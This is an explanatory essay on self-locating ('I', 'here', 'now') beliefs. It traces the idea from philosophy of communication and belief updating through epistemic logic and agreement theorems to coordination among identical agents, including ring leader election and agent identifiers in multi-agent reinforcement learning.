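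A third approach, *restriction*, allows people to copy self-locating beliefs as long as the beliefs are likely to be true for everyone in the conversation. "We are in Amsterdam" and "it's getting hot in here" are usually safe between people in the same room. If this view is right, languages should have no device for passing on a belief like "I am David Hume" unchanged, and a normally safe sentence should cause misunderstanding when speaker and hearer differ in the relevant way. The first prediction looks right, but the second is doubtful. When a friend in another city says on the phone that it's getting hot in here, the hearer doesn't conclude that their own room is getting hot. People understand the remark easily, which suggests that they were translating all along. Restriction also doesn't explain how people understand "my trousers are on fire", so that sentence needs some other explanation.

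*Multicentring* gives the content of a conversation one marked place per participant. The content of Andy's remark is then the set of all

(w, t, ⟨i₁, i₂⟩)

such that, in world w at time t, i₁ is addressing i₂ and i₁'s trousers are on fire. If Andy had said "You are better at basketball than me", the set would contain the cases in which i₂ is the better player. Andy would derive the belief that he is the worse player of the two, and Mike the belief that he is the better one. Neither of them believes the set itself, which describes the state of the conversation, so the Stanford Encyclopedia treats this as a way of carrying out recentring. It makes the translation explicit, but a participant has to know which place is his before he can use it. That is easy in a conversation between two people, because a speaker normally knows that he is speaking. It is harder for one of forty machines that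 receive the same broadcast.

### Two robots and a charger

Robot A stands at (0, 0) on a map marked in metres and faces north. It detects a charger 3 m to its left, at (−3, 0). Robot B stands at (0, 5), faces south and needs to charge. If A sends "the charger is 3 m to my left" and B copies this belief, B will go 3 m to its own left, which is east, and end up at (3, 5), almost 8 m from the charger.

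Subtracting B's position from the charger's gives (−3, 0) − (0, 5) = (−3, −5), so the charger is 3 m west and 5 m south of B. B faces south, so south is ahead of it and west is to its right, and it should believe "the charger is 5 m ahead and 3 m to my right". In general, if a robot at p has unit vectors f pointing forward and r pointing right, an object at c is (c − p)·f ahead of it and (c − p)·r to its right. For B, f is (0, −1) and r is (−1, 0), which gives 5 and 3.

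B can reach this belief from several different messages, but each requires it to know something about itself.

| What A passes on | What B must know about itself | What B concludes |
|---|---|---|
| "3 m to my left", copied | Nothing | 3 m to my left, which is wrong |
| "3 m to my left", translated | The sender is 5 m ahead of me and faces me | 5 m ahead, 3 m to my right |
| "3 m to the left of robot A" | Robot A is 5 m ahead of me and faces me | 5 m ahead, 3 m to my right |
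| "At (−3, 0)" | I am at (0, 5) and face south | 5 m ahead, 3 m to my right |
| "3 m further west than I am", copied | I face south | 3 m to my right, at an unknown distance ahead or behind |
| "3 m to the left of i₁, who is 5 m ahead of i₂ and faces i₂" | I am i₂ | 5 m ahead, 3 m to my right |

If B can see A, it can work out that A's left is its own right without a map, and neither robot needs to know its coordinates. But B must know which robot sent the message, and it can't translate anything if A is behind a wall and B has no other way of telling where A is.

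Map coordinates solve the problem of the wall, and a hundred other robots could use the same message. Decentring removes the self-locating element from the message, but both robots still need self-locating knowledge. A can send (−3, 0) only if it knows that it is at (0, 0) and faces north. B can use those coordinates only if it knows its own position and heading. If B wrongly believes that it faces north, it will conclude that the charger is 5 m behind it and 3 m to its left, and drive away from it. If B knows its coordinates but not its heading, it can work out only that the charger is about 5.8 m away in some direction.

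The restricted message in the fifth row is true for both robots only because they happen to be on the same north–south line. One of them has to know this before B copies the message, and even then B doesn't learn how far forward to go.

### From one time to another

Like a speaker and a hearer, a person at one time and the same person later are at different positions. Standard Bayesian theory uses a single rule, *conditioning*, to get from earlier credences to later ones. If P is an agent's credence function before learning E, the new credence in any hypothesis H should be

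P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

This works well when an agent gradually learns about something that doesn't change, such as the atomic number of lead. It can also handle discoveries about one's own position. Perry's credence that he is the messy shopper goes from low to high when he notices the sack. In an example from Titelbaum (2008), a flyer who learns that it is 6 p.m. may also rationally change her degree of belief.

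But at 11.30 Perry's professor is certain of N, "it is not yet noon", so P(N) = 1. Then P(N and E) = P(E) for any evidence E, and the formula gives P(N given E) = 1. (If P(E) = 0, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer.) Whatever he learns, he will remain certain that it is not yet noon, his credence that it is now noon will stay at 0, and he will miss his meeting. Richard Jeffrey's more flexible rule, which allows for uncertain evidence, has the same result, because it takes a weighted average of P(N given E) over the possible pieces of evidence, and each of those values is 1.

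Caie points out in *Agreement Theorems for Self-Locating Belief* that this objection applies only to conditioning earlier credences on later evidence. An agent could instead keep a starting credence function that assigns credence 1 only to necessary truths, and at each time condition it on everything she knows then. At noon, the professor no longer knows that it is not yet noon, so nothing keeps his credence in that claim at 1. This avoids the problem, but his beliefs at 11.30 then affect his credences at noon only through what he still knows.

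According to *Belief update*, many philosophers accept that consequence and think that no rules govern how earlier self-locating beliefs lead to later ones. It also discusses the alternative that such beliefs should change in step with the time, so that someone who thinks "it is Sunday" one day thinks "it is Monday" the next. *Against Self-Location* (2024) takes a more radical view of "pure" self-locating credences, which it distinguishes from those that only look self-locating and really concern ordinary facts about the world. If reason doesn't require any particular assignment of pure credences, any way of updating them is permissible as long as the results are consistent. This would not excuse the professor, whose belief about the time is tied to ordinary facts about clocks and the sun.

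Moss treats updating as communication between an earlier and a later self. On her account, an agent first uses what she recalls from her earlier self to form hypothetical credences, much as she might use another person's testimony, and then revises them in light of what she has learned since. The comparison is imperfect because a later self inherits a whole stock of beliefs at once, whereas a hearer gets one sentence at a time, but the repairs proposed for communication also apply to updating.

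Suppose that on Wednesday a woman has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain today. On Namjoong Kim's recentring rule, her credence on Thursday that it rained *yesterday* should be 0.6, unless she has learned something relevant. On the decentring rules of Joseph Halpern and Christopher Meacham, her credence that it rains *on Wednesday* should stay at 0.6. Moss and Stalnaker use a belief directly about the day, that it rains *on that day*. She can replace "today" with "yesterday" only if she knows that one day has passed. She can use "Wednesday" only if she knew what day it was. To use "that day", she only needs to be able to think of the same day again, as Rip Van Winkle could even after losing count of the years.

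### The professor falls asleep

To compare Halpern's rule with Titelbaum's, suppose the professor feels himself dozing off at 11.30 in an office without a clock. He gives a credence of 0.7 to a short doze, from which he would wake at 11.50, and 0.3 to a long one, from which he would wake at 12.10. When he wakes, he can't tell which it was. He should now have a credence of 0.7 that it is not yet noon, although he was certain of it when he dozed off.

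Halpern (2005), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, models agents using *runs*. A run is one complete history of a system, and a *point* is a run together with a time. At each point an agent has a local state, which contains all the information it has access to, and it can't distinguish points at which its local state is the same. The professor's two possible dozes are two runs. He wakes up once in each, so he learns nothing from waking about which run he is in, and his credences in them stay at 0.7 and 0.3. He wakes before noon in the first run and after noon in the second, so his credence that it is not yet noon is 0.7. None of his credences had to fall from certainty, because the ones he carried over were about runs, and "it is not yet noon" is a claim about a point.

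Titelbaum's rule gives the same answer in a different way. He looks for beliefs whose truth value does not change between the earlier and later times, and the agent must be certain of this at both times. "I wake from this doze before noon" passes this test, but "It is not yet noon" does not. The professor had a credence of 0.7 that he would wake before noon, and he keeps it. On waking, he is certain that he has only just woken, so he is certain that it is not yet noon if and only if he woke before noon. His credence that it is not yet noon is therefore also 0.7.

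The rules differ in what they can carry over. The Stanford Encyclopedia classes Halpern's as decentring and Titelbaum's as restriction. An amnesiac who is half sure that he is Lingens can be certain that whether he is Lingens won't change overnight, so Titelbaum's rule allows him to wake up still half sure. A run describes what happens to each agent but not which agent he is, so an account that carried over only credences about runs would have to get his belief about who he is from somewhere else. Titelbaum's rule has trouble when an agent has no unchanging belief that can stand in for the changing one. This happens most clearly when he may wake twice in the same state and can't tell the wakings apart, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Halpern extends his approach to that problem in two ways, which give different answers.

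Halpern argues that the trouble comes from not knowing the time and can arise without forgetting. The professor, for example, need not have forgotten anything. Halpern calls a system *synchronous* if an agent can always tell points at different times apart, meaning that whenever its local state is the same at (r, m) and (r′, m′), m = m′. Computer scientists have to build synchrony into a system. In one of his examples, Alice tosses two coins, and Bob learns how the first landed only after she has tossed the second. After the first toss, Bob has learned nothing about the coins, and if his local state is still empty, he can't tell that time from the start. For him to know that one toss has happened, his state must contain at least a "tick", so keeping track of time takes memory even when he has nothing else to remember.

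### Logics that contain "I"

Computer scientists also needed to specify what a machine must know before it can act. In the 1990s, Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque developed a logic of robot action that separates indexical knowledge from objective knowledge. A robot that knows where an object is relative to itself can usually go and pick it up without knowing the object's absolute position. A specification that required map coordinates would therefore require more than the robot needs, as it would for robot B when B can see A. Logics of knowledge for several agents often assume that each agent has exactly one fixed name, so they cannot represent anonymous agents, agents with several names, or descriptions such as "the robot on my left". Adam Grove and Halpern developed logics that drop this assumption.

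*Facebook and the epistemic logic of friendship* (Seligman, Liu and Girard, 2013) presents a logic in which a sentence is true or false of an agent in a state of the world. An agent paired with a state is a centred world without the time. The letter d stands for "I am in danger", K for "I know that" and F for "all my friends". K varies the state and keeps the agent fixed, so Kd is true of Bella if she is in danger in every state she can't rule out. F moves to other agents within the same state. The order of K and F therefore matters. KFd means "I know that all my friends are in danger", and FKd means "each of my friends knows that he or she is in danger".

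Because K never changes the agent, everyone in this logic knows who they are. "I am Bella" is true of Bella in every state, so she can't fail to know it. The logic therefore can't describe Lingens in the library, who doesn't know who he is, though it can describe Mike's response to Andy's burning trousers.

It is well suited to messages whose meaning depends on the sender or the receiver. For example, someone might send "you are my friend" to all of her friends and nobody else. Anyone can do this truthfully, because the sender chooses the receivers for being her friends. A receiver may still learn from the message that she is the sender's friend. Telling each friend "you are in danger" can also have a different effect from telling them "all my friends are in danger", because the second message may reveal what the other friends know.

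Groups can have indexical knowledge too. A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone in it knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In a Cold War example from the same paper, the police are about to interrogate all spies and their friends, and Erik is a spy. Let G stand for "I am a friend of Erik's". In slightly simplified notation, the formula

[c(G)] d

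reads "it is common knowledge among Erik's friends that they are in danger". To check whether it is true, start from any member of G and move to any state that this member can't rule out. From there, pick any member of G in the new state and do the same again, as often as you like. In every state that you can reach in this way, including the one you started from, d must be true of every member of G. The knowledge is indexical for each member, since Bella would express her share of it as "I am in danger".

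Seligman and colleagues take the formula to imply that each of Erik's friends knows that she herself is in danger. On their definition, this follows only if she knows that she is his friend. Suppose it is common knowledge that Erik is a spy, but his friend Dora isn't sure whether she counts as one. The formula is true because Erik's friends, whoever they are, are in danger in every state that anyone considers possible. But Dora can't rule out a state in which she is not his friend and is safe. Like Perry in the supermarket, she has a true belief about people who fit a description but doesn't realise that she fits it. The implication does hold if G includes only people who know that they are Erik's friends, a kind of group the paper also mentions.

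Logics without an "I" can handle some of the same problems by switching between the perspectives of named agents. Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination*, describe Anne, who wants Bob to be able to use her apartment while she is away. If she left the key under the mat, she would know that Bob could get it there. But when the planning program shifts to Bob's perspective, it includes a state in which there is nothing under the mat, so Anne can't expect him to look. In an improved plan, she also calls him to say where the key is. The program assigns each action to exactly one named agent, so anyone carrying out the plan still has to know which name is theirs.

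### What it is to agree completely

Robots A and B agree about where the charger is, even though one would describe it as to its left and the other as ahead and to its right. If all beliefs were impersonal, two people would agree completely when they believed all the same propositions. *Shared indexical belief* objects that the usual technical treatments of self-locating belief remove this account of agreement without replacing it.

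Two agents can disagree even when their beliefs have the same content. On Lewis's account, Hume and the madman Heimson believe the same thing when each thinks "I wrote the *Treatise*", but they would quarrel if they met. Agents can also disagree when they accept all the same impersonal propositions. Lewis's two gods know all the impersonal facts. If each became convinced that he is the one on the tallest mountain, they would still agree about what their world is like, but they couldn't both be right about which god is which.

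Contents with one marked place per participant suggest a better test of agreement. For each god, list the cases (w, t, ⟨i₁, i₂⟩) that his beliefs leave open, always putting the first god in the first place. The first god leaves open only the case in which i₁ is on the tallest mountain, and the second only the case in which i₂ is, so their lists have nothing in common. The robots' lists can be identical, because a single layout makes both of their beliefs true. On this proposal, two agents agree completely if their lists are the same and they give each case the same credence. They may still be wrong. For example, the gods' lists would match if each god took himself for the other. The test applies only if each agent can think of the other as "you". Strangers who have never heard of each other can't do this, so they can agree or disagree only about impersonal matters.

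*First-Person Propositions* (Caie and Ninan, 2025) describes a central dispute over whether people believe propositions or, as Lewis held, properties. Both sides can use the test, because it compares the cases that people leave open and does not depend on which side is right.

Agreement in credence is harder to secure. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that agents with a common prior, meaning the same starting credences, can't "agree to disagree". Suppose each agent forms his credence in some proposition by conditioning the prior on what he knows. If this and the resulting credences are common knowledge, the credences must be equal. The theorem also assumes common knowledge that the agents know what they know and what they don't. It would be no surprise if this result failed for self-locating beliefs, since Michael Caie may be sure that he is Michael Caie while everyone else is sure that they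 are not. As the forum post *agreement on anthropics* explains, Aumann's theorem doesn't require a blog's reader and its author to be equally confident in "I am the author". It seems to require only that they agree on how likely a particular person is to be the author.

Caie shows that even this kind of agreement can fail. His example has two worlds, w₁ and w₂, and two agents, a₁ and a₂, who exist in both. The agents share a prior over the four centred worlds, and each then learns who he is.

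| | Prior for w₁ | Prior for w₂ | Credence in w₁ after learning this |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a₁" | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| "I am a₂" | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 |

The first agent conditions on being a₁ and gets (1/8) / (1/8 + 3/8) = 1/4. The second gets 3/4. They disagree about which world is actual, an impersonal question, even though their credences, evidence and prior are common knowledge. Talking does not help them, because when a₁ says "I am a₁", a₂ is told only that a₁ is a₁, which he already knew. a₁'s credence changed because of a self-locating belief that a₂ can't adopt without error.

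This prior seems hard to justify, since it treats being a₁ as evidence against w₁ even though both agents exist in both worlds. If it instead gave credence 1/4 to each of the four centred worlds, so that the two positions within each world had equal credence, both agents would have credence 1/2 in w₁. Caie proves that some priors guarantee agreement on impersonal propositions among agents who know everything about each other's knowledge. He also shows that a natural indifference condition on the prior, together with certain other constraints, guarantees agreement.

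One can also reason in the opposite direction, starting with how ideal agents ought to agree and working out what their credences should be. In *Agreement and Updating For Self-Locating Belief*, Caie (2018) imagines two perfectly rational people who tell each other everything they know, until further communication would be pointless. He argues that some plausible principles about the credences such people may have lead to surprising conclusions about how anyone should respond to self-locating information. Anyone who rejects those conclusions must also reject one of the principles, and so allow that two ideally rational people could share all the information they can and still be permitted a pattern of credences that the principles rule out.

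## How agents with the same information divide tasks

Two machines, A and B, stand at opposite ends of a heavy gate. The gate opens if A pulls its lever up and B pushes its lever down, and no other combination moves it. The machines have a *shared goal*, meaning they rank all outcomes alike, so both receive the same payoff, 1 if the gate opens and 0 if it doesn't. They have to act at the same moment and can't send messages.

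If each machine knows which one it is, they get 1. Suppose instead that both know everything in the last paragraph, but neither knows whether it is A or B, and nothing it can see favours either answer. Since they have the same program and the same information, they will follow the same rule. Such a rule, which may involve randomness, is a *symmetric strategy*. Here it can only be "go up with probability p". A then goes up with probability p and B goes down with probability 1 − p, so the expected payoff is

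p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)².

This reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p is one half, and a rule without randomness gets 0. The machines therefore gain 3/4 from each knowing which one it is, although they have the same goals and neither lacks any impersonal fact about the gate.

Informing just one of them gets part of the way. Suppose an engineer tells one machine which it is, choosing A or B by the toss of a coin, and the other machine knows only that this has happened. The informed machine does its part and the other guesses, so the gate opens half the time. (If the engineer always informed A, a machine that had heard nothing could work out that it was B.)

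Many papers use the XOR game, which is easier than the lever game because two players get 1 whenever they choose different actions. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proves that two players with one shared rule can expect at most one half, since their expected payoff is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rule picks a given action. In the lever game, the expected payoff is half as large because only one of the two ways of splitting up is rewarded.

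The two games also differ in how much random numbers help. Suppose the machines can each draw a random number and compare the results. They can agree that the machine with the higher number goes up and the other goes down, so they always choose differently, which solves the XOR game. In the lever game, this method opens the gate only half the time, because drawing the higher number is no evidence of being A.

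| What the agents have | XOR game | Lever game |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, no randomness | 0 | 0 |
| One rule with private coin tosses | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Private random numbers that they can compare | 1 | 1/2 |
| Knowledge of which agent each one is | 1 | 1 |

### Having a name and knowing it

Announcing "A up, B down" over a loudspeaker wouldn't help the machines, even if both heard and believed it. They already know that the gate opens that way, and both would still have the same probability of responding in any given way. A public coin toss wouldn't help either. An engineer would have to tell A, and only A, "You are A."

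The machines could have name plates on their backs, where their own cameras can't see them. The engineer could then use the names to write instructions and to record which machine got it wrong. Each machine may also know that one of them is called A, the other is called B, and A should go up. Even then, they get only 1/4. To get 1, each must know which name is its own.

An agent can also know its own name without knowing anyone else's. In 1979 Ernest Chang and Rosemary Roberts published a method for choosing a leader among computers in a ring, where each has a different number and knows only its own. Each computer sends its number clockwise. It passes on any number higher than its own and discards any lower one. Only the highest number gets all the way round, and the computer that sent it becomes the leader. That computer must recognise the number as its own, but no computer needs a list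 of the others.

### Identical processors in a ring

Electing a leader means that exactly one processor ends up in a state marked "leader" and all the rest in a state marked "not leader". In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that in some networks, identical processors with no numbers to tell them apart can't do this without randomness. The usual proof for a ring is by induction.

Let n processors run the same deterministic program from the same starting state. In each round, every processor sends one message to its left neighbour and one to its right, receives their messages, and changes state.

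1. Before the first round, all the processors are in the same state.
2. Suppose they are all in the same state s after k rounds. The program is deterministic, so every processor sends the same message, L, to its left and the same message, R, to its right.
3. Every processor therefore receives R from its left neighbour and L from its right neighbour.
4. The new state depends only on s, R and L, so all the processors are in the same state after k + 1 rounds.
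5. By induction, they are in the same state after every round. If one of them ever enters the "leader" state, all n do so together.

Extra memory, more time and knowledge of n make no difference, because the argument doesn't depend on them. Storing a full map of the ring in every processor, with a note that processor 1 should lead, wouldn't help either. The note would be part of the common starting state, like the announcement that all the machines at the gate received. The argument assumes that the processors work in rounds, but it also covers programs that have to work whatever the timing, because those programs must also work when all the processors happen to keep in step.

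Step 2 fails if the processors can toss coins. Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh showed in 1981 that a ring of identical processors can elect a leader using randomness, as long as they know how many of them there are. In a simple version, every processor draws a number from 1 to n and sends it around the ring. If several share the highest number, they draw again and the others drop out. This repeats until one processor alone has the highest number. With three processors, 15 of the 27 equally likely draws have a single highest number, so the first attempt succeeds with probability 5/9. The procedure ends with probability 1, but it isn't certain to end within any fixed number of rounds.

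Each processor needs to know n, the number of processors in the ring, to tell when its number has gone all the way round. Suppose a program could elect a leader without knowing n, and that it sometimes does so in a ring of three after a certain series of coin tosses. In a much larger ring, each successive group of three processors along a long stretch might by chance get the same series. A processor in the middle of the stretch would then receive the same messages as in the ring of three and declare itself leader. A second such stretch elsewhere could produce another leader.

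Once there is a single leader, it can number the processors by sending a counter round the ring. Each processor takes the number it receives as its name and adds one before passing it on. Every processor can then tell whether an instruction such as "processor 3 checks the disk" applies to it.

### Using the history of play

Agents that meet repeatedly can use their past interactions to divide tasks. In 1990, the economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller analysed this for players who start with no shared way to tell their roles or options apart. These players choose at random until they succeed, and the successful round gives them a precedent to follow.

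A failed attempt to coordinate can help agents succeed on the next one. Suppose two people want to meet at one of three doors that look alike, and they have no common names for the doors. If each chooses at random, they meet with probability 1/3. If they miss each other and each sees where the other went, both can go next to the one door that neither chose. With only two doors, a miss gives them no way to single out either door, so they have to guess again.

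If the machines play the lever game repeatedly, and can see and remember each other's moves, they can learn which one they are. As long as both go up or both go down, they learn nothing and toss again. The first time their moves differ, each machine can work out from the payoff which one it is. If the gate opened, the one that went up is A, and both should repeat their moves. If it stayed shut, the one that went up is B, and they should swap. They lose 1.5 rounds on average while learning this, and none afterwards.

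If the machines see only whether the gate opened, a failure is weaker evidence of which machine each one is. A machine that went up and failed should lower its credence that it is A from 1/2 to 1/3, because going up fails half the time for A and every time for B. Switching gives it the best chance in the next round, and if both machines switch, the gate opens with probability 1/3 instead of 1/4. Without memory of earlier rounds, the machines would have a 1/4 chance in every round.

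A precedent also helps agents coordinate only if they share it. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which two agents move left or right and get +1 if they choose the same side and −1 if they don't. One pair of agents may learn in training always to go left, and another pair always to go right. Each pair gets +1 every time, but an agent from one pair playing with an agent from the other gets −1 every time. Muglich and colleagues call this failure "mutually incompatible symmetry breaking".

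### "What should we do?"

Standard game theory can't always justify choosing even an obviously best outcome. In a game called Hi-Lo, two players each choose High or Low. If both choose High they get 2 each, if both choose Low they get 1 each, and otherwise they get nothing. Both do best if both choose High, but Low is the best reply to Low, so a player who asks "What should I do?" needs to know what the other will do. High is the better choice only if the other player will choose it with probability above 1/3, and the other player's choice depends on the first player's in the same way.

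Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and others proposed that people get out of this circle by *team reasoning*. A member of the team asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the team, and then does her part in it. At the gate, the reasoning would run:

1. We want the gate to open.
2. It opens only if A goes up and B goes down.
3. So we should have A go up and B go down.
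4. I am A.
5. So I should go up.

In Hi-Lo the fourth line hardly matters, because both players have the same part, "choose High", and a member who didn't know which player she was could still do it. At the gate, team reasoning gets both machines to the third line but not to the fourth.

In *Rational Coordination Without Beliefs*, Colombo and Guala (2023) argue that rational players can ignore each other's beliefs. In their "belief-less reasoning", a player looks for the combination of strategies that is best for both players and does her part in it. They support this with a principle about which information is relevant to a decision, which they think every theory of rational choice must satisfy, and they use it to justify some versions of team reasoning. This approach is attractive because it avoids the circularity in Hi-Lo, where each player's best choice depends on what she expects the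 other to choose.

Other researchers think that coordination needs many layers of belief about others. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) studies two players who each decide whether to attack. Attacking together has the highest payoff if conditions are good, but attacking alone is worse than staying at home. For example, if a successful joint attack is worth 3, staying at home 1 and attacking alone 0, a player should attack only when more than one-third confident that conditions are good and that the other player will attack. Whether the other player attacks depends on how confident they are of the same things, and so on without end. Of four models tested on data from earlier experiments, the best fit was one in which people attack more often when this mutual confidence is stronger.

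The two views conflict less than they seem to. Krafft and colleagues' players receive different evidence about the conditions, so each has something to learn about what the other believes. In Hi-Lo, both players can see everything, so Colombo and Guala's shortcut seems reasonable.

The method fails when two best outcomes are mirror images. In the XOR game, "you up, me down" is exactly as good as "me up, you down", so no combination is uniquely best for both of us. Colombo and Guala accept a limit of this kind, noting that a player can't identify what to do if some other outcome is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for one player without being worse for another. They say this is why the method doesn't apply to Chicken, in which each of two drivers would rather the other swerved.

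Adding beliefs about the other player doesn't solve the XOR game either. If both players know that they think alike, any reason one finds for going up is also a reason for the other to go up, and they collide. The lever game, by contrast, has a single best outcome, which reasoning without beliefs about the other player can identify, but a machine that doesn't know whether it is A can't tell which part to play.

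One solution is for the players to compare rules instead of outcomes, each choosing the rule that would be best if both followed it. In the XOR game, the only such rule is to toss a fair coin, and a player can work this out without forming a view of what the other believes. The players then win with probability 1/2, the highest that agents with the same information can achieve without messages or memory.

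### The best rule for everybody

An agent may gain nothing by departing from such a rule alone, even when a better outcome is possible. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two identical self-driving taxis. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. The taxis get 2 if they split up and 1 if they both drive to the same place. If each taxi chooses by tossing a fair coin, they get 1.5 on average, the most that any symmetric strategy achieves here. But if one taxi tosses a coin, the average is 1.5 whatever the other does, so neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. The pair of coin tosses is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies from which no single player gains by departing.

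Their main theorem generalises this. Take any game in which all players get the same payoff and some of them are interchangeable, and consider only strategies that treat interchangeable players alike. If no small change of that sort improves the payoff, then no single player can improve it either, by any change, small or large. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that one player would gain an amount d by switching to some action a.
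2. Let all m players who are interchangeable with it, itself included, switch to a with a small probability e, and otherwise act as before.
3. The chance that exactly one of them switches is about me, and in that case the team gains d on average.
4. The chance that two or more switch is at most about m²e²/2. However bad the result is then, the loss is at most some constant times e².
5. For small enough e, the gain of about med is larger than the loss. So a small symmetric change would have improved the payoff, contrary to what we assumed.

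Emmons and colleagues point out that a game becomes symmetric when designers must choose the agents' rules before anyone knows who will be in which role. This applies to the lever game, even though A and B have different jobs. If each of the two machines is equally likely to be A, then splitting up either way is worth 1/2 on average, so the lever game is an XOR game with half the payoff.

If a team has settled on the best shared rule, retraining a single member won't help, but changing two or more together might. For example, once one taxi leans even slightly towards home, the other does strictly better by driving to work. Emmons and colleagues prove that, setting aside certain degenerate games, the best shared rule is unstable, meaning that small joint changes like this can improve on it, exactly when it involves randomness. In computer-generated games with two to five players and two to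 five actions, the best shared rule they could find was unstable in 36% to 60% of games with random payoffs, depending on game size. It was always stable in games designed so that everyone does best by choosing the same action.

Knowing one's role is sometimes worth less than it is at the gate. In another of their examples, ten robots choose between actions a, b and c. They get 1 if all of them choose a, slightly more than 1 if one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and otherwise nothing. If each robot chose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, they would get the larger reward only about 39% of the time. They do much better if they all choose a, so knowing which robot should choose b would gain them only the small amount above 1.

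The same mathematics describes a single agent that forgets. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives the example of a footballer taking a penalty. She chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets her choice, and chooses again just before she kicks. The shot works only if the two choices match, so she has to coordinate with herself as if she were a team whose members can't talk.

### One network for a whole team

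Engineers who train teams of robots or game characters also face this problem. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and reward, and they often all run copies of one neural network. The network implements a *policy*, a rule that determines what an agent does given what it observes. Sharing the network reduces computation and lets each agent benefit from the others' experience. But if the network is deterministic, copies that receive the same input produce the same output, like the processors in the ring.

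The usual remedy is to add an agent identifier to the input, for example a row of zeros with a single 1 in the agent's position. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that one network can learn the best behaviour for every agent if no two agents ever receive the same observation, and adding an identifier ensures that their observations always differ. In the lever game, the identifier serves as each agent's name, and the network learns during training what the agent with each name should do.

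This works less well in practice than the proof might suggest. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, trained teams on a game that rewards members for choosing different actions and on another that rewards them for choosing the same one. The agents could see everyone's previous moves. The average rewards, with a maximum of 1, were:

| Rewarded behaviour | Agents | Shared network | Shared network with identifier | Separate networks |
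|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions | 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Different actions | 16 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Same action | 2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Same action | 16 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

The identifier helped when agents had to differ, but much less than giving them separate networks. It did harm when they had to act alike, because the network could then treat them differently needlessly. The agents already had the information about who they were, and Tessera and colleagues trace the trouble to how the network learns to use it. When two agents see the same thing but should act differently, the adjustments that would improve one agent's behaviour undo those that would improve the other's. A network that received only the identifier, and nothing about the game, was better at choosing different actions than one that received both. The design by Tessera and colleagues reduces this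 interference by using the identifier to generate separate weights for each agent.

Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of removing agents' identifiers. Agents sharing one network had to reach a single goal on square grids 8 to 32 cells wide. With identifiers, teams on small, sparsely filled grids learned to get every agent there reliably, while larger or more crowded grids led to unstable behaviour or jams. Without identifiers, the success rate was the same at every density and no coordinated regime appeared. This result is suggestive, but all the agents had the same destination, so the experiment is more about avoiding each other than dividing tasks.

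An identifier also ties the neural network to a team of a fixed size. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) calls this the "agent ID dilemma". A neural network trained with room for twenty identifiers has no input for a twenty-first agent. For agents that manage parts of a railway, the paper instead uses a policy based on each agent's location in the rail network, regardless of which agent it is. This works if places that need different treatment can be told apart.

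Names can also depend on the arbitrary order of a list. In *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) trained three simulated agents to spread out over three landmarks. Their transformer read the team as an ordered list and learned a marker for each place in it. The agents learned to act differently from one another, with all three choosing the same action only 18.7% of the time. But shuffling the list without moving any agent changed 49.8% of the actions.

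They then penalised the network during training for reacting to the agents' order. With a weak penalty, shuffling changed only 19.6% of the actions, but all three agents now chose the same action 73.9% of the time. The easiest way for a network to ignore the agents' order is to give them all the same action. With four agents, the same penalty made every agent choose the same action at every step.

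It is less clear how much harm this does. If shuffling the list only swaps the agents' jobs, all the jobs still get done. Problems could arise if the order changed halfway through a task, or if different machines held the list in different orders. Acting alike also didn't always lower the reward. In the tests with four agents, two of the penalised teams always acted in unison. One had the best score, −28.04, and the other, trained with a stronger penalty, had the worst, −82.00. The team trained without a penalty scored −58.43. Those tests used a single training run for each setting, so the scores may be mostly due to chance.

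Agents can divide tasks with random numbers instead of fixed names. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) have each agent draw a random number at every step and share it with the team. Each agent then takes account only of teammates with higher numbers, so copies of one network process the same scene differently. This is much like Itai and Rodeh's method, with new ranks at every step. In the XOR game, the ranked agents scored 1.0. Standard methods with a shared network scored 0 when agents always took the network's highest-rated action, and 0.5 when they chose at random in proportion to its ratings.

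The other results are more mixed. Agents that had learned in pairs to choose different actions from a set of three scored 0 in a team of three, where choosing at random would have scored 0.22. With five agents, the method failed to learn the game. Random play then succeeds only 5!/5⁵ of the time, just under 4%, so there was hardly any reward to learn from. In a battle game based on StarCraft, ranked agents won 83.2% of the battles they had trained on, while the standard methods won all of them. But ranked agents won 49.7% of larger battles they had never seen, and the same network won none of these without the ranks or with unstructured noise in their place.

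In a task where agents gathered food that kept reappearing in random places, the ranks made no difference. The agents were in different places and saw different things, which was enough to make them act differently.

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, separate whether a team should divide its tasks from how its members manage to do so. Suppose four agents each have one unit of effort to spread over four tasks. A task's score is the largest effort that any one agent puts into it, and the team's reward is its lowest task score. If every agent spreads its effort evenly, the team gets 1/4. If each agent takes a different task, the team gets 1, a gain of 3/4. If a task's score is instead the average effort put into it, the team gets 1/4 either way. In general, specialising helps when a task benefits from concentrating effort in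 one agent and the team's reward depends on no task being neglected.

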